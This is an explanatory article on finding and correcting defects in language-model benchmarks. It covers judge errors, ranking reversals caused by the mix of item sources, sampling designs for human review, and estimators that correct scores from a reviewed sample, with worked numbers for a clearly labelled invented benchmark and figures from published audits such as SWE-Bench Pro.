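Many benchmarks with open-ended answers use a language model to judge each response against a stored reference answer. If the judge makes a mistake, the score can be misleading even when the item is sound. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) tried to separate judges' mistakes from faults in the items in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*.

The team began with Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. A mathematician went through all of them twice, and the team edited 647. They set aside 247 that a judge couldn't grade fairly against a single reference answer, such as problems that require a proof. One problem was to find the perimeter of a figure that wasn't included. GPT-5 replied that the figure was missing, and the judge marked this sensible response as wrong.

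Ballon and colleagues then had five models solve the other 4,181 problems and graded the same responses with both Omni-Judge, the benchmark's original judge, and the newer GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro moved up to first place when GPT-5 mini was the judge. The judges differed most on the hardest problems, where Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did but scored Kimi K2 Thinking about 4 points higher. The responses and reference answers were the same, so the change in rank came from the judge.

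The two judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from faulty items, 11 of which had wrong or incomplete reference answers. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it didn't recognize two forms of the same answer as equal.

One of the 14 is to find all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists four pairs, but 9 and 2 also work, because 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a complete answer. GPT-5 mini, usually the more accurate judge, marked it wrong because it followed its instructions to trust the reference, while Omni-Judge accepted it. Using a more accurate judge therefore doesn't correct a wrong reference answer, and may mean it is applied more strictly.

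If the 100 disagreements were typical, about 47 of the 338 come from faulty items. This doesn't give a defect rate for the benchmark, because the mathematicians didn't examine answers on which the judges agreed, and two judges that both rely on a wrong reference answer will usually agree.

A simple scoring rule can change a model's rank more than the defects do. On PubHealthBench's reviewed questions, GPT-4o was right 91.8% of the time when it answered, which would tie it for fourth place among 24 models. But Harris and colleagues counted its frequent refusals as wrong, which lowered its score to 80.7% and put it in 18th place.

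### How the mix can reverse a ranking

The share of items from each source can decide which model comes first, even if every item is sound. Suppose two models have these scores:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written items | 80% | 84% |
| Machine-generated items | 90% | 88% |
| Whole benchmark, 80% machine-generated | 88% | 87.2% |
| Whole benchmark, half from each source | 85% | 86% |

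X leads in the invented benchmark, where 80% of the items are machine-generated. The same models would tie if that share were two thirds, and Y would lead if it were half. A reader who sees only the overall scores can't tell that the ranking depends on the mix of items.

A pattern like this could arise because the machine-generated items are easier, because X generated them, or because the models differ in what they do well. The mix of human-written and machine-generated items often depends on cost rather than on what the benchmark is meant to measure. A generator can write another thousand items for a few dollars, and if all items count equally, the human-written ones then make up a smaller share of the score.

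Builders can avoid this by choosing the weights themselves, for example by counting each source as half of the score regardless of how many items it has. The combined score would then be less precise, because the 400 human-written items would have as much influence as the 1,600 machine-generated ones. Y's four-point lead on the human-written items has a margin of error of about five points either way, if we treat the two scores as independent. Equal weights also need a justification, since no mix is neutral. Reporting a separate score for each source lets readers see that the ranking depends on the mix and apply their own weights.

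### BenchMaker's formula for trusting a comparison

Yuan and colleagues knew that some of BenchMaker's labels were wrong, so they derived a formula for how far to trust a ranking based on them. They assumed that two models get credit on defective items at the same rate. The defects then shrink the gap between the models by the factor 1 − d, and dividing by 1 − d recovers the true gap. But this also divides the gap's standard error by 1 − d, so the defect rate cancels out:

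> z = (A − B) × √N / √(A × (1 − A) + B × (1 − B))

A and B are the observed scores, N is the number of items, and z is the gap measured in standard errors. Yuan and colleagues conclude that some wrong labels don't affect the statistical significance of a ranking as long as the errors are unbiased.

X and Y score 90% and 88% on the 1,600 machine-generated items, which gives a z of 1.81. The paper's last step uses 1 − Φ(z) as the probability that the leading model is really better, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This gives 3.5% for X, which can't be right because X is ahead, and a larger lead would lower the figure further. The formula actually gives a p-value, the chance of a lead at least this large if the two models were equally good. The probability that X is better is closer to Φ(z), or 96.5%, if there was no earlier reason to favour either model.

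Even with that correction, the defect rate cancels only for scores already observed, and defects still make a real difference harder to detect. If 20% of the items are defective, a true gap of 2 points shrinks to about 1.6, and a benchmark needs roughly 56% more items to detect it equally well.

The assumption of equal credit matters more. Suppose a generator and another model each answer 80% of the sound items correctly, and 7.5% of the items are defective, as in the sample that Yuan and colleagues checked. If the generator gets credit on 90% of the defective items because it repeats its own mistakes, and the other model gets credit on 30%, their scores are 80.75% and 76.25%. With 500 items, the corrected formula gives a 96% probability that the generator is better, although the two are equally good. With 2,000 items, the probability is more than 99.9%. Adding items increases the probability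 of the wrong conclusion because the formula counts the advantage from the defects as ability.

The PubHealthBench results provide a milder test with real models. The corrected formula gives a 61% probability that GPT-4.1 is better than o1 when applied to the scores on all 760 reviewed questions, and 42% when applied to the valid questions alone. Neither is far from 50%, but including the invalid questions changed which model came out as more likely to be better.

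The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although both models answered the same questions. Suppose X alone was right on 80 of the 1,600 items, Y alone was right on 48, and on the rest both were right or both were wrong. X still leads by 32 items, or two points, but a calculation based on the 128 items where the models differ gives a z of 2.8 instead of 1.81. The formula therefore understates the evidence for a real difference in this case, though it can overstate it when many items come from the same template.

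If the models get credit on defective items at different rates, the true gap within one source is

> true gap = (observed gap − d × difference in g) / (1 − d)

A reviewed sample usually gives a poor estimate of the difference in g. The invented benchmark's reviewers found only 8 defective items, so the estimated difference between two models could be off by almost 50 percentage points either way. At a defect rate of 4.5%, that alone makes the gap on the machine-generated items uncertain by about two points, as much as X's whole lead.

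## How to allocate limited review and report its results

The random sample of 160 items in the invented benchmark gave reviewers an estimate of the defect rate, but they could repair only 8 of about 80 defective items. If they had read the 160 most suspicious items instead, they would probably have repaired more, but they would have had no estimate of the defect rate among the rest.

Suspicious items can be mislabeled far more often than average. *Hard or Mislabeled?* collected pictures that models tend to fail on, and human annotators judged 41% of them to be mislabeled. In a study by Northcutt and colleagues, workers rejected only about 6% of the labels in ImageNet, one of the sources of such pictures.

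A review can serve both aims if the builders divide the review hours between them. Suppose 80 of the 1,600 machine-generated items are defective. A program ranks the 1,600 items from most to least suspect, and 40% of the top 60 and 20% of the next 100 are defective. The table shows what reviewers could expect from 160 readings.

| Items read | Defects found | Estimated defects among the 1,600 (95% margin) |
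|---|---|---|
| 160 at random | 8 | 80 ± 51 |
| Top 60, then 100 at random from the other 1,540 | 28 | 80 ± 55 |
| Top 160 | 44 | At least 44 |

In the second row, the reviewers count the defects in the top 60 directly and use the random 100 to estimate the number in the other 1,540. They find more than three times as many defects as they would with a purely random sample, and their estimate is almost as precise. If the program is useless, the margin grows to 64, but the estimate is still right on average.

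### Dividing a random sample among generators

When several models wrote the items, the builders also have to decide how many to read from each. For a precise estimate of the overall defect rate, the best division is the *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934. Each generator's items form a stratum, and

> number of items to read from a stratum is proportional to N × √(p × (1 − p))

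where N is the number of items in the stratum and p is their defect rate. The square root is the standard deviation of a single item. It is 0 if all the items are sound or all are defective, because one reading would then be enough, and it is largest at a defect rate of 50%.

The formula comes from asking where one more reading would reduce the variance of the overall estimate most. If a stratum contains a share w of all items and reviewers read n of them, it adds w² × p(1 − p)/n to that variance. One more reading reduces this by about w² × p(1 − p)/n². Moving a reading from a stratum where this reduction is smaller to one where it is larger lowers the overall variance, so the best division makes the reduction, and therefore its square root w√(p(1 − p))/n, equal in all strata.

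Suppose generator A wrote 1,200 of the 1,600 items and 2% of them are defective, while B wrote the other 400 and 14% are defective, so the overall rate is again 5%. The formula gives A a weight of 1,200 × 0.14 = 168 and B a weight of 400 × 0.347 = 139, so A gets 88 of the 160 readings and B gets 72.

| Division of 160 readings | From A | From B | Margin for the overall rate | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
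| In proportion to size | 120 | 40 | ±3.3 points | 8 |
| Neyman | 88 | 72 | ±3.0 points | 12 |
| Neyman, with the two rates guessed the wrong way round | 141 | 19 | ±4.3 points | 5 |
| Everything from B | 0 | 160 | No estimate for A | 22 |

The correct Neyman allocation brings a modest gain, equivalent to about 35 extra readings. An allocation based on a wrong guess loses more than that and gives a wider margin of error than the ±3.4 points of a simple random sample. The best allocation also depends on the aim. More than half of the readings should go to A for the estimate, although a reader who only wants to find defects should ignore A.

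The builders don't know the defect rates before the review, so they have to guess them. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works when the guess comes from an automatic judge. They used 19 question-answering systems for which people had already judged whether each of 1,000 answers was supported by its cited evidence. They grouped the answers by the automatic judge's score, then simulated having only 250 human judgements per system.

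Allocating human judgements according to the judge's estimate of how much each group varies reduced the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, compared with proportional allocation. The change in error ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the judge was almost certain that the answers in its top group were supported, so that group received five human judgements instead of 25, even though people had accepted only 77% of its answers.

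Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling within groups of items with similar scores. Grouping is the safer part of the method, and leaving it out raised the mean squared error by 7% to 62% on three datasets of human preferences. They also tried using a first batch of human judgements to decide how to divide review among the groups. This usually improved the estimates for the 19 systems, but the ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. Builders who adjust the division as they go therefore need intervals designed for that.

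*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* describes a procedure that updates the guessed error rate of each stratum after the auditors read each record. It chooses the next stratum partly by the Neyman rule and partly in proportion to the number of unread records. Inverse-probability weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, and the interval stays valid no matter when the auditors stop.

The main test used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. Estimating the share of wrong species labels to within two percentage points took a median of 603 expert checks, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. The error rate may be the wrong target, however, because some errors affect the results more than others. Expert correction lowered the records' biodiversity score from 8.16 to 4.94, because labelling a cow as a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common antelopes changes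 little. A benchmark builder who cares mainly about one category's score could likewise direct human review to the items whose errors would affect that score most.

### Flagging suspect items from models' results

Reviewers can produce the suspicion ranking in the first table without looking at the questions. Truong and colleagues, whose work on GSM8K came up in the previous section, get theirs from the pattern of right and wrong marks across many models.

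They start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that average captures everything the marks reveal about a model's ability, then the benchmark measures a single ability, and the marks follow the *Rasch model* from educational testing:

> probability of a correct mark = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A more able model has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Models with high total scores should therefore do better on each item than models with low ones, and models that answer one item correctly should be more likely to answer any other correctly. Items that don't fit this pattern are suspect.

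Six models have total scores of 95, 90, 85, 70, 60 and 50. On a sound item, the top four might answer correctly and the other two incorrectly. The correlation between the models' marks on that item and their total scores would then be 0.87. Now suppose the prime-number question is wrongly labeled B, which is 27. The top three models and the fifth choose 29 and get no credit, while the fourth and sixth choose 27 and get credit. The correlation is then −0.65.

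This *item-total correlation* is one of three statistics that Truong and colleagues use. The second, the *tetrachoric correlation*, is calculated for pairs of items. It assumes that an answer is marked right when some underlying quantity reaches a threshold, and estimates how strongly the two items' underlying quantities are related. An item's score is its average correlation with all the other items. The third, *item scalability*, adds up the item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce. All three should be positive for a sound item.

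On GSM8K, all three measures found the known invalid questions faster than simpler measures such as how much the models disagreed, though each failed to flag some that another flagged. The researchers used the tetrachoric correlation to pick the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks for experts to read. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw. On GSM8K, the expert also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier revision had missed.

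The 84% is the precision of the flags on one benchmark. It shows that the reviewers' time was well spent, but says nothing about how many flawed questions lay outside the 50. Several kinds of defect would tend to stay there:

- If every model gets the same mark on an item, there is no variation to correlate with anything. This happens when all the models share a misconception that matches a wrong label.
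- If stronger models are more likely to reproduce a wrong label, as may have happened on ImageNet, the correlation is positive and the item looks excellent.
- If the whole set is too easy, or lacks the questions that real users ask, no single item stands out.

The method can also flag sound items. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark measuring several abilities can have negative correlations without any defects. Mixed benchmarks are particularly at risk. If 80% of the items come from a generator, they dominate the total score, and the method may flag a good human-written item because it tests something different. Ranking each source's items separately would reduce the problem.

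A new benchmark also won't have enough data for this method, since the researchers recommend results from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations. Builders can instead have a model review the items. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, together with some models' responses, and 98% of the questions it flagged as invalid were in fact invalid.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool for checking benchmark tasks that involve running code. It uses a model to look for contradictions between a task's instructions, reference solution, grading script and software setup. In one task, which had passed several rounds of human review, the instructions name a file of heart recordings sampled 1,000 times a second, but the reference solution reads a different file sampled 100 times a second.

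Tu and colleagues tested the tool on 50 bioinformatics tasks in which experts had independently found 24 problems. Five models together identified 20 of the 24 (83%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 64% to 93%), for under $15. This is a useful measure of what the tool misses because the experts' list didn't depend on it. The tool also found 12 problems in another benchmark, and the benchmark's makers confirmed all of them. But the tool produced that list, so it can't be used to measure what the tool missed. Even the experts' list may be incomplete, so Tu and colleagues treat a match with it as agreement and don't count every extra finding as a false alarm.

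### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a newer set of programming tasks, SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation based on an audit of the 731 public tasks, which it describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times and could run the tests and inspect the surrounding code. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken. In the other, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken.

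To limit anchoring, the engineers formed their own judgement from the task and its reference solution before using the filter's analysis. They could still change their minds afterwards, so the final labels aren't fully independent of that analysis. The filter seems to have raised few false alarms, since even among the 37 flagged tasks that the engineers' review did not count as broken, none had "not broken" as its most common label.

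OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, which lies between the two reviews' results of 27.4% and 34.1%. Both results are lower limits because they count the 445 unflagged tasks as sound, though nobody gave those tasks the deeper review. If 10% of the unflagged tasks were also broken, the engineers' rate would rise from 34.1% to 40%. Reviewing a random 100 of the 445 would have removed most of this uncertainty. If none of those 100 were broken, the filter would probably have missed no more than about 13 broken tasks.

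OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro may have missed more problems, because weak tests are easy to overlook, as in SWE-bench Verified. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem in only 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A LessWrong post, *swe bench pro is even worse*, describes a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly drawn tasks in which weak tests were the most common problem. In one task, registration was supposed to work without an email address, but both tests supplied one. The post's standard for a weak test may be stricter than OpenAI's, so comparing the two audits can't give a miss rate, though the results are consistent with OpenAI's audit having missed some weak tests.

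The scores support the same conclusion. By the time of the audit, the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. The engineers' review judged 249 tasks broken, which left 482. Even a model that solved all 482 would have needed to pass 105 broken tasks to reach that score, which weak tests would allow.

### Correcting a score without reading every item

A random reviewed sample can improve a model's score as well as estimate the defect rate. The builders have the model's marks on all the items under the original labels, and correct marks for the few items they reviewed. Using only the first includes the label errors, while using only the second discards most of the data. The *difference estimator* combines them:

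> corrected score = mean original mark on all items + mean of (correct mark − original mark) on the reviewed items

Suppose a model gets 1,360 of the 1,600 machine-generated items right according to the original labels, or 85%. Reviewers correct the labels of 8 of the 160 items they read, and each correction changes the model's answer from wrong to right. The mean correction is 8/160, or 5 percentage points, so the corrected score is 90%.

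If the model originally got 136 of the 160 reviewed items right and corrections raise that to 144, scoring those items alone also gives 90%. If the sample had happened to include a few more easy items, the model might have originally got 140 right. The same gain of eight would then bring the score on the reviewed items alone to 92.5%. The difference estimator would still give 90%, because it uses the original marks on all 1,600 items to adjust for the easier sample.

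The benefit appears in the margin of error. For a simple random sample of n from N items,

> variance of the corrected score = (1 − n/N) × S²/n

where S² is the variance of the corrections. Here, 5% of the corrections are 1 and the rest are 0, so S² is about 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. For the reviewed items alone, the same formula applies to the marks themselves, whose variance is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09.

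| Method | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, all 1,600 items | 85% | ±1.7 points, but ignores label errors |
| Reviewed items only | 90% | ±4.4 points |
| Difference estimator | 90% | ±3.2 points |

Reviewers would have to read about 280 items to get a margin of 3.2 points from the reviewed items alone. The interval in the first row is the narrowest and the only one that excludes the likely answer. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which brought this approach to machine-learning researchers' attention, likewise reports that intervals based on uncorrected machine predictions excluded the true value in every one of its applications.

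Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the method's basic formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. One practical difference is what the margin covers. The ±3.2 points describe uncertainty about the score the model would get on these 1,600 items if someone corrected all the labels. If the items stand for a larger pool of possible questions, the margin grows to about ±3.5 points.

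To include the human-written items, the builders only need to weight the score from each source by its share of the benchmark. Reviewers have already checked all 400 human-written items. If the model scores 80% on them, its corrected score for the whole benchmark is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 90, or 88%, with a margin of about 2.6 points. Its score before the machine-generated items are corrected is 84%.

Corrections can also lower the score, when a model's answer had matched a wrong label. If four of the eight corrections raise the score and four lower it, the mean correction is zero. The score stays at 85%, but the margin is still about 3.3 points, since another sample might have had six of one kind and two of the other. An item that can't be repaired has no correct mark, so the builders have to estimate both how many items are sound and how many of those the model answered correctly, then divide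 the second number by the first.

Repairing the eight labels raises the model's score on the 1,600 items to 85.5%. Adding the 5-point correction to that figure would count the eight repairs twice. The builders should apply the correction either to the original score or only to the 1,440 unread items.

The basic formula gives the original marks full weight, which is too much when the labels are poor. A tuned version multiplies their contribution by a factor λ:

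> corrected score = mean correct mark on the reviewed items + λ × (mean original mark on all items − mean original mark on the reviewed items)

With λ = 1, this is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it does not use the unread items. The best λ is the covariance of the correct and original marks divided by the variance of the original marks. In the example, that is 0.085/0.1275, or 0.67, which would reduce the margin to about 2.7 points.

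Builders have to estimate λ from the reviewed sample, which adds some error. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) work out when this error makes the tuned version worse than the reviewed items alone. For normally distributed data, the tuned version helps only if the correlation between the two kinds of mark is at least 1/√(n − 2). This minimum is 0.08 for 160 reviewed items and 0.21 for 24. Right and wrong marks aren't normally distributed, but the correlation in the example is 0.79, far above either minimum.

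Builders who compare models need a separate correction for each one. Suppose the corrections lower the generator's score by two points, because it had matched its own wrong labels, and raise another model's by four. Adding the average correction of one point to both scores would leave the generator six points too high relative to the other model. Mozer derives this bias for experiments in which a model scores two groups of texts, and reviewing more items doesn't reduce it.

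If one generator's labels are worse than another's, calculating the correction separately for each generator's items can narrow the margin of error. Fisch and Maynez (2024) found this in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* for groups in which an automatic grader's accuracy differs. But a more precise score for each model doesn't guarantee a better ranking. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, some methods that reduced the error of individual scores were worse at picking the best system.

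No version of the formula can correct for mistakes that reviewers don't notice. If they caught only half of the wrong labels in the sample, and correcting each missed label would also have changed the item's score from 0 to 1, the true score in the example would be about 95% instead of 90%. The average correction from flagged items is typically much too large for the rest, so builders can't use it for them. They can repair flagged items directly, then apply the formula to the others using a random sample of those.

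### What builders should report

Readers can repeat these calculations, or judge whether they make sense, only if the builders publish the right details. For the invented benchmark, a short table would be enough:

| Detail | Invented benchmark |
|---|---|
| Counts by source | 400 human-written items, all reviewed; 1,600 machine-generated items, 160 reviewed |
| How the sample was drawn | At random from the final set of machine-generated items, before repairs |
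| What counted as a defect | A wrong label, a second correct option or missing information, but not a silly wrong option |
| Result | 8 of 160 defective (5%; 95% Wilson interval 2.6% to 9.6%) |
| Reviewers | Two mathematics teachers, one per item, who had not helped write the items |
| What reviewers saw | The question and options first, and the label only after they had answered |
| Repairs | 8 machine-generated and 4 human-written items; the other 1,440 unchanged |
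| One model's scores | 80% on human-written items; 85.5% on machine-generated items after repairs, or an estimated 90% ± 3.2 points with all labels corrected |

The counts let a reader calculate a different interval or pool the result with a later review, which isn't possible with only "5%". If the items had unequal chances of selection, the builders also need to publish those chances. A builder who only ran an acceptance test should report the plan and its two risks. When the labels are matters of judgement, the row on reviewers needs more detail, including backgrounds that could affect their answers.

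Published practice falls well short of this. The survey of 591 dataset papers by Klie and colleagues also found that only 18% of the papers involving human annotation reported an error rate. The mean reported rate was 8.3% and the median was 6%. Of the papers on labelled datasets, 46% didn't clearly explain how they combined several people's labels into one. More than half of the papers that reported annotator agreement didn't interpret the figure, and none gave a confidence interval.

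Automatically created datasets were checked even less. Of 293 papers describing such datasets, 16 mentioned any human validation. Ten of those 16 reported an error rate, ranging from 1.4% to 16.6% with a median of 8.6%. The datasets in the other 277 papers may be no worse, but readers can't tell. Most of these datasets were made before language models were widely used to generate data, and came from web pages or automatic labeling rules.

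For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Models had generated at least some of the items in 31% of the benchmarks, and 48% used synthetic examples to increase their size. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A reader of the typical paper therefore can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance, even if every label is correct.

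These percentages are approximate. One expert coded each paper, and a second independently coded a random sample of 46. Their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 across 30 questions. Klie and colleagues' survey relied on a single annotator who went through the papers several times. Both teams disclose these limitations, so readers can allow for them.

Klie and colleagues recommend reporting the number and background of annotators and validators, the sizes of the dataset and any checked subset, how disagreements were settled, and error rates with intervals. The checklist from Bean and colleagues adds a justified sample size, uncertainty estimates for all main scores, and the demographics of human raters. Bean and colleagues also tell builders to verify the quality of *all* items, especially in large or automatically generated sets, which is sound advice for a few hundred items but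 often impractical for thousands. Neither list includes what reviewers saw before they decided, or separate scores by source.

With little extra work, builders can also mark in the released data which items they drew at random for review and keep the original labels beside the corrected ones. Anyone who tests a new model can then calculate its corrected score without further review. But developers can also use the marks to see which labels are reliable, so a builder who fears that they will train on those items could keep the list private and run the calculation on request.
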